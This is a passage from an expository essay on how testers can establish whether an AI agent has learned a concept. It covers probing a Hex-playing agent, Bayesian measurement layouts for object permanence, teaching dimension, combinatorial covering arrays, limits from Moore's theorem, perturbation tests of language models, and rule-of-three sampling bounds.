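Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient to establish that the agent has the concept. They also acknowledge that in every positive test the opponent is about to complete a chain, so the agent could pass with the rule "interrupt the opponent's soon-to-be-winning chain". In reply, they point out that pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, and that the agent would still have to use the particular pattern to interrupt the chain. The differences in pass rates aren't strong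 evidence, since some chains may be harder to block than others.

This weakness arises because the opponent's chain, added to give the agent a reason to use the bridge, also gave it a simpler reason to make the same move. Without the chain, the simpler rule no longer applies, but AlphaZero's indifference to how quickly it wins becomes a problem again. Since neither kind of board is enough alone, a tester could use both and see whether the agent chooses the bridge move more often than chance on the unforced ones.

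### When the agent learned the bridge

Lovering and colleagues also looked inside the network with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from an agent's internal activations, in this case whether a board contains a given pattern. For each concept they generated 2,500 boards, some containing the pattern and others with the same pieces scattered. They trained a separate probe on each layer of the network.

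A probe may score well because a pattern is easy to detect from the positions of the pieces, even if the network has done nothing useful with it. To account for this, the researchers also trained control probes on boards with the cells rearranged in a fixed way. A rearranged board contains the same information as the original, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex. They subtracted the control probe's accuracy from the ordinary probe's and called the difference selectivity.

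Selectivity was high for patterns already connected to the player's edges, where using the pattern is enough to win, and slightly lower for patterns in the middle of the board. The final layers encoded the connected patterns best, while the middle layers best encoded the unconnected ones. Two patterns called ladders had low selectivity, but perhaps only because they lie along the edge of the board and have few arrangements, which makes them easy for any probe to detect.

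Probes for dead and captured cells were less successful than those for other concepts, which may suggest that the agent hadn't learned to recognise these cells, rather than that it recognised them but didn't use that information. If training never penalises wasted moves, it provides little signal for telling them apart from useful ones, which could explain why the agent hadn't learned to recognise the cells.

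The order of events during training is perhaps the most useful result for Ruiz's question, which was *when* the agent learned that a pickaxe is a tool. Lovering and colleagues counted learning as having started at the first checkpoint with a 5 per cent improvement over the baseline. Here is roughly what happened:

- The right move began to stand out from the alternatives in the agent's scores before the agent chose it reliably.
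- About halfway through training, the agent started to do better on the behavioural tests. The search improved before the network's own suggestions did.
- Probe accuracy began to rise after that, except for the ladders, which the probes could detect easily.
- Both behaviour and probe accuracy levelled off near the end of training.

Their explanation is that the search discovers the concepts by looking ahead, and the network then learns them by imitating the search. The question of when an agent learned the bridge therefore has at least three defensible answers, depending on whether one means the search, the network's suggestions or the internal representation. An early pass by the search is particularly hard to interpret. On a forced board the opponent threatens to win very soon, so the search may find the reply by looking a couple of moves ahead, without any stored knowledge of bridges.

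The probes don't show what the passes mean either, because a network can encode information that it never uses. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent misplayed the boards where the network failed to recognise the pattern, and they left it to later work to test whether the encoded information affects the agent's play.

### Comparing tests that differ in one respect

A single test can rarely show whether an agent failed because it lacks the concept or because of a confound, but a set of tests may. If an agent can't fetch a reward from behind an opaque wall, it helps to know whether it can fetch one from the same place when the wall is transparent.

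To make comparisons like this, the tester has to record how the tests differ. In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell, Burden and colleagues show what this adds to an ordinary score. They used results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 contest in which agents moved around a 3D arena looking for rewards. They took the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tests, where the agent only had to reach a reward in an open space, and labelled each test with its features. The task should be harder when the reward is smaller, farther away or behind the agent at the start. Other features, such as the reward's colour and whether it is on the left or the right, should make no difference.

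Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates, but only Juohmaru's results clearly depended on the size and distance of the reward. It did well when rewards were large and close, and badly when they were small and distant. Burnell and colleagues suggest that Juohmaru may be the better agent to deploy, since people would know when to expect it to fail.

The features also help predict results on new tests. Predictions based on each agent's average score were wrong 33.6 per cent of the time. A model that also used the features was wrong 19.7 per cent of the time, or 20.6 per cent when the only features were size, distance and whether the reward was behind the agent. An average score also depends on the mix of tests. Burnell and colleagues point out that adding a thousand tests with the reward right in front of the agent would raise its score without making it any better at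 navigation.

Labels can't make up for a poorly balanced set of tests, though. In these tests, rewards behind the agent also tended to be farther away (a correlation of 0.66). If an agent fails on distant rewards behind it, the tester needs to try distant rewards in front of it or close rewards behind it to find out which feature causes the failure.

### Object permanence and measurement layouts

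Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) went from describing patterns like these to estimating the abilities behind them in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. Their main example is O-PIAAGETS, a battery of tests for object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. The battery uses the same 3D environment as the contest.

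One group of tests is based on an experiment with apes and three cups. The agent watches a reward drop behind one of several screens, then has to climb a ramp to reach it. It can't go back if it takes the wrong ramp, so it can't succeed by trying each place in turn. An agent with perfect object permanence might still fail because it can't climb ramps, forgets where the reward went or falls into lava. Besides the 359 cup tests in which the reward is hidden, the battery therefore includes 239 similar control tests in which it stays visible because the screens are transparent or absent.

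The analysis starts with the features of each test and whether the agent passed it. Burden and colleagues used 2,188 tests. The features included how long the reward stayed hidden, how many hiding places there were, how far away the reward was, and whether there were ramps, platforms or lava.

Next comes the measurement layout, a diagram of which abilities and features affect success, with a formula for each connection. Many of the formulas compare an ability with a demand on the same scale. If a test hides the reward for three seconds, for example, the agent's memory ability is also a number of seconds. The chance of meeting the demand is

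1 / (1 + e^(demand − ability))

which is 50 per cent when ability and demand are equal, and rises towards 100 per cent as ability exceeds demand. Burden and colleagues then multiply the chances for the different abilities, because good navigation is no help to an agent that can't see the reward. The layout also allows for random noise and for a tendency to turn left or right.

The tester then uses Bayesian inference to work back from the results to the agent's abilities. The method starts with a broad range of possible levels for each ability and gives more weight to combinations that would have made the agent's passes and failures likely. This produces a profile with an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for each ability. The tester can put the profile back into the formulas to predict results on new tests.

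### An example with two abilities

Suppose there are only two abilities, navigation and object permanence, and each is either weak (level 1) or strong (level 5). Every test has a navigation demand of 3. Tests with a hidden reward also have an object-permanence demand of 3. By the formula above, a strong ability meets its demand 88 per cent of the time and a weak one 12 per cent.

When the reward is hidden, an agent that is strong in both abilities passes 78 per cent of the time (0.88 × 0.88). An agent that is strong in only one passes about 10 per cent of the time, and an agent that is strong in neither passes about 1 per cent of the time. When the reward is visible, passing depends only on navigation.

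The tester starts with no opinion, so she gives each of the four possible profiles a probability of 25 per cent. The agent fails a hidden test and passes a visible one, then fails another hidden test and passes another visible one.

| Navigation | Object permanence | At the start | After failing a hidden test | After also passing a visible test | After one more of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
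| Strong | Strong | 25% | 7% | 16% | 6% |
| Strong | Weak | 25% | 30% | 65% | 91% |
| Weak | Strong | 25% | 30% | 9% | 2% |
| Weak | Weak | 25% | 33% | 10% | 2% |

The failure alone doesn't show which ability is weak. It leaves a 63 per cent chance that navigation is weak and the same chance that object permanence is weak. Passing the visible test lowers the chance of weak navigation to 19 per cent. This makes weak navigation a less likely explanation for the failure, so the chance of weak object permanence rises to 75 per cent, even though the visible test doesn't involve object permanence. After four tests, the chances are 4 per cent for weak navigation and 93 per cent for weak object permanence.

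The agent has passed half its tests, so its average score predicts a 50 per cent chance of passing any new one. Its profile predicts a 14 per cent chance if the reward is hidden and an 85 per cent chance if it is visible.

An agent with good object permanence would produce the same four results if it avoided red things and the screens hiding the reward were all red. Because the model does not include colour, it would still give a 93 per cent chance of weak object permanence, and more tests with red screens would only raise that figure.

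### How well it recovered known abilities

Nobody knows the true abilities of a real agent, so Burden and colleagues checked their method on 30 simulated ones. One team of researchers, Team A, invented the agents and generated their results. Team B built the measurement layout and tried to work out what each agent was like without knowing how Team A had designed it.

Team B gave a correct description in around 75 per cent of cases. It did particularly well with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness. One such agent passed 95 per cent of tests without lava but 10 per cent of tests with it, and Team B identified lava as the problem.

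The numerical estimates were rougher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.28 for object permanence and 0.38 for ramps. Burden and colleagues call the errors modest for most abilities. That seems generous, because 0.28 is more than a quarter of the scale. For the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout, the error for object permanence fell to 0.13, which suggests that much of the error came from features missing from the layout. For example, two agents nearly always failed when a screen was a strong shade of red or green, and Team B hadn't included colour.

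Burden and colleagues used the method to predict each agent's results on tests they had held back. Its predictions were more accurate than those based on the agent's average score for 21 of the 30 agents, equally accurate for four and less accurate for five.

However, accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct profile. Team A designed one agent to pass the cup tests and basic navigation tests but fail the other tests of object permanence. Team B's layout had an entry for platforms but none for the type of test, and the cup tests happened to be the only object-permanence tests without platforms. So Team B concluded that the agent had poor object permanence and trouble with platforms. This was wrong, but it predicted the held-back tests almost perfectly, because platforms and test type were paired in the same way in those tests. A tester would notice the mistake only on a new kind of test,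 such as a cup test with a platform.

The method also missed both agents that Burden and colleagues call fraudsters. These agents had no object permanence and went to wherever they had last seen the reward. This strategy passes nearly all the tests in the battery. It fails only on some tests adapted from an experiment with chicks, in which the reward rolls away, the lights go out, and the reward changes direction in the dark. Only 36 of the chick tests required object permanence. The fraudsters' failures on these affected the overall fit so little that the method estimated their object permanence to be as high as that of an agent that passed everything, with about the same certainty.

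Burden and colleagues suggest giving tests like these extra weight when an agent does well on everything else. That should help, but the tester has to know in advance which few tests are decisive. A tester who had never thought of the strategy "go to where the reward was last visible" would have no reason to give the chick tests extra weight, and might not have included them at all.

### What the method assumes about the abilities

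A measurement layout assumes that the listed abilities and biases are the ones that matter, and attributes the effects of anything else to noise or to the wrong ability. Burden and colleagues advise that if the estimates remain very uncertain, the tester should suspect that there are too few tests or that the list is incomplete. This is good advice, but it would not have exposed the fraudsters, because the estimates for them were wrong yet showed little uncertainty.

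The tester must also decide how the abilities combine. Multiplying them assumes that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. This assumption is reasonable for seeing and walking but less obviously so for memory, since an agent that kept its camera pointed at the hiding place might not need to remember it.

Finally, the battery has to vary the demands separately. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied measurement layouts to the Melting Pot contest, where agents have to deal with unfamiliar partners and rivals. The organisers had marked each of 16 demands on cooperation as present or absent in each of the 51 final scenarios. Three of the demands (time pressure, choosing a partner and ostracism) always appeared in the same scenarios, so no analysis of the results could have separated their effects.

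Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate demands. They also removed any demand that wasn't associated with lower scores, reasoning that a genuine demand should make a task harder. Seven demands remained, but the researchers acknowledge that some of those they removed may also represent important abilities.

Even so, the profiles showed, as the rankings did not, that higher-scoring entries did especially well where none of the listed demands was present, and that some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity or at following conventions. The contest's organisers had reported that the winner used hand-written rules for particular environments. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. If so, a high score in the cooperation contest was poor evidence that an entry was cooperative.

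Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demands of each of 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities because the two models didn't agree reliably about them. Many of the other 16 tended to occur in the same questions, so they merged these into eight broader abilities. The final list therefore depends partly on which questions people happen to have written.

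The researchers combined abilities using a formula with an adjustable setting, rather than assuming that abilities multiply. At one extreme, the model averages how far each ability exceeds or falls short of its demand, so a strength can offset a weakness. At the other, only the weakest ability counts. The researchers tried several settings on 20 simulated agents and chose one between these extremes, where the correlation between true and estimated abilities averaged 0.84.

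They also found that an agent with high abilities on hard questions produces the same results as one with lower abilities on questions that are easier across the board. When they estimated the baseline difficulty separately for each agent, they recovered its relative strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92) but its overall level poorly (0.12). Assuming the same baseline for all the agents raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98.

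These correlations come from an easier check than the one with two teams. Prunty and colleagues used the same formulas to generate the simulated results and to analyse them, so no agent could have a weakness or trick that the model didn't allow for. They say this shows only that the method can recover abilities if its assumptions are true.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six real language models, and object permanence had the lowest average estimate of the eight abilities. It was also the hardest to separate from the others, and the questions were mostly text, so the result is weak evidence of how these models would do in a 3D arena. A deployed system might not need the ability if a separate program tracked objects for it. The ratings also describe what a task requires of a person, and an AI system may do the same task in another way. Prunty and colleagues conclude that the framework cannot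 resolve this by itself, and that researchers will have to compare its predictions with how systems perform in actual use.

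## How many tests would cover every case

Suppose the tester has controlled for every confound, so that a pass with two bronze pickaxes proves that the agent refuses to stack bronze pickaxes. Ruiz did not say how many such tests would show that it refuses to stack tools in general, but we can work out the number for a small example.

### Twenty-four tools

Minetest Game has pickaxes, shovels, axes and swords, each in six materials, which makes 24 tools. The tester runs the stacking test with a pair of each, and an agent with the concept refuses all 24 times.

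If the agent could have learned either answer for each tool, its rule is a list of 24 answers, each "refuse" or "stack". There are 2^24 such lists, or 16,777,216. When the agent passes the first test, the tester can cross out every list that has "stack" for that tool, which is half of them. Each further pass halves the number again. After 23 passes, two rules remain, the concept and a rival rule. A rival rule agrees with the concept on every case tested and differs on some other case. Here it differs only on the 24th tool, so the tester needs the 24th test to distinguish the two.

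If all 16,777,216 rules were equally likely to begin with, 23 passes would not make a 24th more likely. The two remaining rules would each have a probability of 50 per cent, so the tester would know no more about the last tool than before the first test. Someone who expects another pass is assuming that agents tend to treat similar tools alike. That assumption is often reasonable, but the 23 passes can't establish it.

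An assumption of this kind can sharply reduce the number of tests needed. If the agent's rule can depend only on the material, there are 2^6 = 64 possible rules, and six tests are enough, one for each material. If it can depend only on the type of tool, there are 16 possible rules, and four tests are enough. The tester doesn't need to know which assumption is true. A wooden pickaxe, a stone shovel, a steel axe, a bronze sword, a Mese pickaxe and a diamond shovel cover every material and every type, so an agent that stacks all bronze tools or all axes will fail at least once.

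The hypothesis class is the set of rules that the tester thinks the agent might have learned. The number of tests needed depends on this class as well as on the number of tools. A tester who chooses too small a class will be too confident that the agent has learned the concept. For example, an agent that stacks only bronze shovels would pass all six tests above.

### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a formal measure of how many examples it takes to single out a rule. In their model, a teacher shows a learner examples with the right answers until only one rule in the class fits them all. The teaching dimension of the class is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest rule, assuming the teacher always chooses the shortest possible list.

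A tester has much the same problem as a teacher, because both want examples that fit only one rule. The shortest list of examples that teaches a concept is therefore also a keystone set, a smallest set of questions that only someone with the right concept answers correctly. Goldman and Kearns also required the examples to work for any learner whose rule fits them, no matter which rules it tends to prefer. This requirement is useful for testing neural networks, since the tester may not know which of several rules a network would tend to learn.

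A small class of rules can need as many tests as a large one, as an example from Goldman and Kearns shows. Applied to the tools, the example is a class of only 25 rules, made up of the concept and the 24 rules that each make an exception for one tool. Each test the agent passes eliminates only one of the exception rules, so confirming that it has the concept with no exception takes 24 tests, as many as with all 16,777,216 rules. If the agent has an exception, the one test it fails identifies its rule, so the teaching dimension drops from 24 to 1 when the concept is removed from the class.

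The class of 25 is easy by another standard measure. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which indicates how many random examples a learner needs to become approximately right, is only 1. A rule with one exception is right about 23 tools out of 24, which is good enough for many purposes. Random sampling, discussed later, makes use of this.

A huge class, on the other hand, may need very few tests. Suppose we describe items by 100 yes-or-no features, and the agent refuses to stack an item if it has every feature on some list. There are 2^100 possible lists, about 10^30. The tester wants to confirm that the list is "has a handle" and "has a head". Three tests are enough:

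- The agent should refuse to stack an item that has a handle and a head but none of the other 98 features. This shows that the agent's list contains nothing else.
- It should stack the same item without the handle, which shows that the handle is on the list.
- It should stack the same item without the head, which shows that the head is on the list too.

If the agent's rule could also require some features to be absent, the tester would need one more test.

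Each test eliminates half of the rules in some classes and only one in others. Goldman and Kearns identified a condition that guarantees halving. For any two rules in the class, the class must also contain the rule that refuses exactly the tools on which they disagree. Each well-chosen test then removes at least half of the remaining rivals, so a class of N rules needs at most log₂(N − 1) + 1 tests, with the logarithm rounded down. This gives 6 tests for the class of 64 material rules and 24 for the class of 16,777,216. The class of 25 doesn't meet the condition, because two rules with different exceptions disagree on just two tools, and no rule in the class refuses only two.

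Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the smallest battery is equivalent to minimum set cover, a well-known problem. Each test covers the rivals that would fail it, and the goal is to cover every rival with as few tests as possible. Nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the smallest battery, but repeatedly choosing the test that covers the most remaining rivals gives a battery within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

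Researchers still use the teaching dimension. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) treats it as the classical model of machine teaching, a field that now has several other models and is applied in reinforcement learning and explainable AI.

### Adding circumstances

So far the agent's rule has depended only on the tool. It may also depend on circumstances such as whether the tools are in the inventory or a chest, whether they are new or worn, and whether it is day or night. Ten such circumstances with two possibilities each have 1,024 combinations, which makes 24,576 cases for 24 tools.

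| What the agent's rule can depend on | Possible rules | Tests to confirm the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it treats all tools alike | 2 | 1 |
| Type | 16 | 4 |
| Material | 64 | 6 |
| The individual tool, with at most one exception | 25 | 24 |
| The individual tool | 16,777,216 | 24 |
| The individual tool and ten circumstances | 2^24,576 | 24,576 |

At one test a second, 24,576 tests take just under seven hours. With twenty circumstances, the tests would take more than nine months, and with thirty, about 800 years.

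Bar-Yam (2013), in *The Limits of Phenomenology*, states this growth as a theorem about describing any system purely by how it responds to conditions. If it takes C bits of information to specify the conditions, and A bits to specify what the system does, then a complete description of its behaviour takes

2^C × A bits

The proof treats the description as a table with one row for each of the 2^C possible conditions. Each row contains an action, which takes A bits. If nothing rules out any of the possible tables, no shorter description can distinguish them all. Bar-Yam acknowledges that logicians already know this result as the size of a truth table, and applies it to scientific method. The table's length grows in proportion to A, but doubles with each extra bit of conditions.

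Pavlov's experiments with dogs were manageable because they had only three yes-or-no conditions: whether the bell had rung with food before, whether it was ringing now, and whether food was present. A table of every case has eight rows, each with one bit for whether the dog salivates. Bar-Yam estimates that a sentence of about 200 letters contains about 200 bits of information, so a table of someone's responses to such sentences would have around 10^60 rows. The table would be even larger for an agent that sees the game as images of 64 by 64 pixels. Even if every pixel were either black or white, the number of possible images would have more than 1,200 digits.

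Real systems can't be as complicated as these tables allow. Bar-Yam uses physics to estimate that about 10^31 bits would describe a human being completely. This is far less than 10^60, so people's responses to different sentences can't all be independent. Similarly, a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters can be described completely in 32 million bits, so it can follow only a tiny fraction of the rules in the full table.

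This doesn't tell the tester how many tests to run. The class of 25 rules was tiny too, and it needed a test for every tool. Bar-Yam says that the argument from physics only shows that a shorter description exists. To use that description, an observer needs a model that predicts what the system will do in unobserved cases, which the observer can then test.

Bar-Yam also argues that experiments presented as model-free have usually assumed a model. A tester who runs every stacking test in daylight and draws a conclusion about tools in general is implicitly using a model in which the time of day doesn't matter.

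### Covering combinations of a few factors

Software testers often make a weaker assumption, that a failure may depend on a few factors at once, but not many. They can then use a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, without including every combination for all the factors.

Here is a covering array for pairs, with three circumstances that have two possibilities each:

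| Test | Place | Condition of the tools | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventory | New | Day |
| 2 | Inventory | Worn | Night |
| 3 | Chest | New | Night |
| 4 | Chest | Worn | Day |

The three factors have eight possible combinations, but the four tests are enough to include every pair of values for any two factors. An agent that mistakenly stacks worn tools in a chest will therefore fail test 4. If it makes this mistake only at night, it will pass all four tests, because the mistake depends on three factors and no test combines worn tools, a chest and night.

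The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a control panel with 34 on–off switches, which has about 17 billion possible settings. Only 33 tests are needed to cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 to cover every combination for any four. So few are enough because each test sets all 34 switches, and so covers one combination for each of the 5,984 groups of three.

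More generally, if there are n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t factors is roughly proportional to v^t × log n. The number of tests therefore grows slowly as factors are added, but exponentially with the size of the combinations to be covered. In another example, Kuhn and colleagues took the settings of an Android phone, which have 172,800 possible combinations. Their software covered all pairs with 29 tests, all triples with 137, all groups of four with 625 and all groups of six with 9,168.

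For the tools, the factors would be material, type and the ten circumstances. Covering all pairs takes at least 24 tests, because there are 24 pairs of a material and a type. Covering all triples takes at least 48. The actual number of tests might be somewhat higher in each case, but it would still be far below 24,576.

Kuhn and colleagues justify stopping at three or four factors by what they call the interaction rule: one or two factors cause most software failures, and larger combinations cause progressively fewer. In a NASA database application, 67 per cent of the failures needed only one factor to trigger them, 93 per cent needed at most two, and 98 per cent at most three. In other kinds of software, four to six factors were enough to account for every failure they studied. NIST reports that it has never seen a failure that involved more than six. Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024),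 in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, conclude that testers can find nearly as many faults as with exhaustive testing while running 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

This is good evidence about programs that people write. In one of the guide's examples, the faulty code runs only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, so the failure depends on two factors because the programmer wrote two conditions. A trained network contains no such list of conditions, and its mistakes may not follow the same pattern. They needn't if the factors are pixels, since the difference between a bronze icon and a steel one is spread over many pixels. The rule might hold for larger factors such as material and place, but the software data can't confirm it.

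A covering array also needs each factor to have only a few values. Kuhn and colleagues recommend no more than eight to ten. For a factor with a wide range, testers divide the range into parts within which the program should behave the same, and test a value from each part. Suppose a program allows access only between 9 am and 5 pm. It should treat 10:20 am and 2:33 pm alike, so testing one of them is enough. Mistakes are more common at the boundaries, so 8:59, 9:00 and 9:01 are worth testing as well.

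The tester finds these boundaries in the program's specification, but an agent may have boundaries of its own. Minetest's stacking rule doesn't depend on how worn a tool is, but the agent might treat a pickaxe differently once its wear bar reaches a particular length or colour. A tester who had only read the rules would have no reason to test on both sides of that point.

### Agents that behave randomly or remember

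These counts all assume that one test settles one case. If the agent's behaviour is partly random, the tester may have to repeat tests, and it isn't obvious which ones. Soloviev and Halpern (2020) analysed choices like this in *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment*, and one of their examples is easy to adapt to concepts. Suppose an agent lacks a concept if it lacks either of two aspects, and each aspect is missing with a probability of 50 per cent. The tester can run only two tests, each right 75 per cent of the time. If the agent fails one test on each aspect, the probability that it lacks the concept is just under 94 per cent. If it fails two tests on the same aspect, the probability is 95 per cent. When a wrong verdict is serious enough, this small difference makes it better to test one aspect twice than to test each once.

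The number of noisy tests needed also depends on how the claim combines its parts. By Soloviev and Halpern's measure, the hardest claims are those whose truth depends on whether the number of true parts is odd or even. For these claims, a mistake about any one part reverses the answer.

Memory causes a more fundamental problem. An agent might refuse to stack bronze pickaxes the first thousand times and then stack them the next time. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved a theorem about machines with a finite number of internal states, where a state is everything the machine retains from its past. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results but that some further experiment could distinguish from the first.

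If the longest test in a battery has 1,000 steps, an agent could count its steps, behave perfectly through step 1,000 and then change. A test with 1,001 steps would catch this agent, but it wouldn't catch an agent that changes one step later. Restarting the agent before each test doesn't help, because no single test is long enough to reach the change.

Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, reach a similar conclusion about learning. They describe a learner that has a numbered list of possible rules and always adopts the first one that fits everything it has observed. If the right rule is on the list, and further observations would eventually contradict each of the others, the learner will reach the right rule after a finite time and keep it. But in general, an outside observer can't know in finite time that this has happened, because the next observation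 might make the learner change its rule again. They therefore think validation may have to continue indefinitely. So Ruiz's question about *when* the agent learned that a pickaxe is a tool could have a definite answer that nobody testing from outside can be sure of.

A limit on the number of states makes a finite set of tests possible again. In 1978 Tsun Chow published a method for constructing one. The method is simplest for the stacking rule, which doesn't require memory. Suppose that the agent isn't random, that the tester can restart it reliably, and that it has at most m states. If the agent can reach a state at all, it can do so within m − 1 steps. So if the tester tries every sequence of m tools, restarting the agent before each sequence, an agent that ever stacks a tool will do so in at least one of them.

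With 24 tools, testing an agent with one state takes 24 tests. Two states take 576 tests, three take 13,824 and five take almost 8 million. Chow's method also handles rules that require memory. If the correct behaviour needs n states, the agent has at most m states and there are k possible inputs, the method uses at most n² × k^(m − n + 1) sequences. Each additional state the agent might have multiplies this limit by k.

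A better method couldn't avoid this growth, because an agent with m states could work like a combination lock that opens only after one particular sequence of m tools. A tester who skipped that sequence would not see it open. Ten bits of memory are enough for 1,024 states, and the number of sequences would then have more than 1,400 digits. Testers also need a source other than the tests for the limit on states, such as the design of the network, because by Moore's theorem behaviour alone can't establish it.

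### Testing which inputs an agent uses

Sometimes the tester only wants to find out whether a system uses the information it receives. The usual approach is to change an input and see whether the output changes as it should. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, worked out how many different changes, or perturbations, this takes.

Their example is a model that watches a video of a falling droplet and reports its speed. It needs three inputs: how far the droplet moves in pixels from one frame to the next (m), how many millimetres each pixel represents, according to a ruler in the picture (c), and how many frames there are per second (f). The correct speed is proportional to m × c × f. Khanbayov and colleagues assume that the model's answer has the form

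answer = κ × m^θ₁ × c^θ₂ × f^θ₃

where κ is a constant and each exponent shows how strongly the answer depends on that input. A model that uses all three inputs correctly has exponents of 1, 1 and 1. An exponent of 0 means that the model ignores the input.

Now the tester multiplies the three inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, and divides the new answer by the old one to get a ratio r. Taking logarithms gives

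log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃

This is one linear equation with three unknowns, so the tester needs three independent equations to solve for all the exponents. In general, n inputs require n independent equations, which means the matrix of log a values must have rank n. Making the same change larger doesn't help, because it only multiplies both sides of an equation the tester already has.

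The three changes in the study were relabelling the ruler, enlarging or shrinking the whole picture, and stating a different frame rate. This is how different models should respond when the factor is 2:

| Change | Uses all three inputs | Ignores only the ruler | Ignores only the frame rate | Always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler's stated scale doubled | Doubles | Same | Doubles | Same |
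| Picture enlarged to twice the size | Same | Doubles | Same | Same |
| Stated frame rate doubled | Doubles | Doubles | Same | Same |

Relabelling the ruler can't distinguish a model that ignores only the ruler from one that ignores everything. Enlarging the picture separates those two, but neither test distinguishes a model that ignores only the frame rate from one that uses all three inputs. Despite the paper's title, one perturbation that changes a single input can be enough to show whether a model of this form uses that input, but it can't show that the model uses all of them.

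The theorem applies only to models whose answers have this form, which mathematicians call log-linear. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that these are the only models for which the ratio r never depends on the starting values. A model that uses the ruler only when the droplet is moving fast, for example, isn't log-linear, and three changes to a video of a slow droplet wouldn't show how it handles a fast one. A few perturbations are enough because the theorem covers only a small class of models, just as six tests were enough for the tools when only the material could matter.

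Another of their results doesn't need this assumption. Suppose the tester asks the model for the ruler's scale and shows it three versions of the ruler equally often: the original, one with the scale halved and one with it doubled. A model that ignores the ruler can be right a third of the time by always giving the original scale, so a score of 33 per cent may be no evidence that a model reads the ruler. In general, the best score for a model that ignores the ruler is the share of tests that use the most common version, as long as no answer can count as correct for two versions and nothing else in the input reveals which version it is.

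Khanbayov and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, on 27 video clips. Each model had 243 trials, which covered every clip with three versions of the ruler and three wordings of the question. The two Qwen models never gave the right scale, and Gemini gave it once in the 240 trials with a usable answer. The marks on the ruler were a sixteenth of an inch apart, or 1.5875 millimetres, but the models nearly always reported a round number such as 1 or 0.5 millimetres. When the researchers told the models to ignore the video and always report the original scale, all three scored exactly a third, far better than without that instruction.

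The researchers had made a similar mistake, at first taking the marks to be 1 millimetre apart. They noticed the error when their speed measurements differed from what the physics of free fall predicts by an average of 40 per cent. If they had not corrected it, a model that always answered "1 millimetre" would have scored a third without reading anything.

Difficulty reading the ruler may not fully explain the low scores. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the scale as text, and still no model changed its answers as correct use of the scale would require. The models may have trouble converting pixels into speeds or handling the unfamiliar mixture of text and video.

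The experiment also provides less support for the theorem than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a complete set of three perturbations on three models, but only the smaller Qwen model received all three, and its answers didn't fit the formula. The reported speed fell by about 20 per cent on average whether the researchers halved or doubled the ruler's scale. Halving implies an exponent of 0.33 and doubling implies an exponent of −0.31, so the model isn't log-linear. Three perturbations are enough to find the exponents of a log-linear model, but this model has no fixed exponents, and the theorem gives no number of tests for it.

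## What random sampling can establish

When there are too many cases to test them all, the tester can draw some at random. Suppose an agent handles 23 of the 24 tools correctly but stacks bronze shovels in every circumstance. One case in 24 involves bronze shovels, so 71 random tests have a 95 per cent chance of catching the mistake. The number of tests needed would be the same with ten circumstances or a thousand, because it depends only on the share of cases the agent gets wrong. However, random tests can only show that the agent is rarely wrong, not that it is never wrong.

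### A standard that allows some mistakes

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, build a definition of understanding on this idea. They hold that understanding a subject is nothing beyond answering questions about it well enough. Their definition starts with a domain, which has four parts:

- a set of questions
- a probability distribution, which determines how often each question comes up
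- a set of possible answers, including "I don't know"
- a scoring rule, which gives each answer to each question a score from 0 to 1

To understand the domain, an agent must average at least a passing grade, such as 0.7. Its probability of giving a "ridiculous" answer, which is one that scores 0, must also stay below a very low ceiling, such as 0.001. "I don't know" might be ridiculous as an answer to 1 + 1, but it is a good answer to a question that nobody can yet answer. For Ruiz's agent, a question would be a situation in the game, and trying to stack two pickaxes would score 0.

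The ceiling on the rate of ridiculous answers is needed because an agent with an average score of 0.9 could still give a ridiculous answer one time in ten. Leyton-Brown and Shoham don't set the ceiling at zero, because no finite number of random tests can distinguish an agent that never gives a ridiculous answer from one that almost never does. They also point out that we credit other people with understanding despite occasional lapses.

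### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has a probability p of failing each random test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The tester can then work out how high p would have to be for a clean record to have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate p is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Cook (2010) explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* that the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

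Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate the limit for different numbers of tests, and also for an agent that gives three ridiculous answers along the way:

| Tests | Upper limit after no ridiculous answers | Upper limit after three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0094 |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00094 |
| 100,000 | 0.000030 | 0.000094 |

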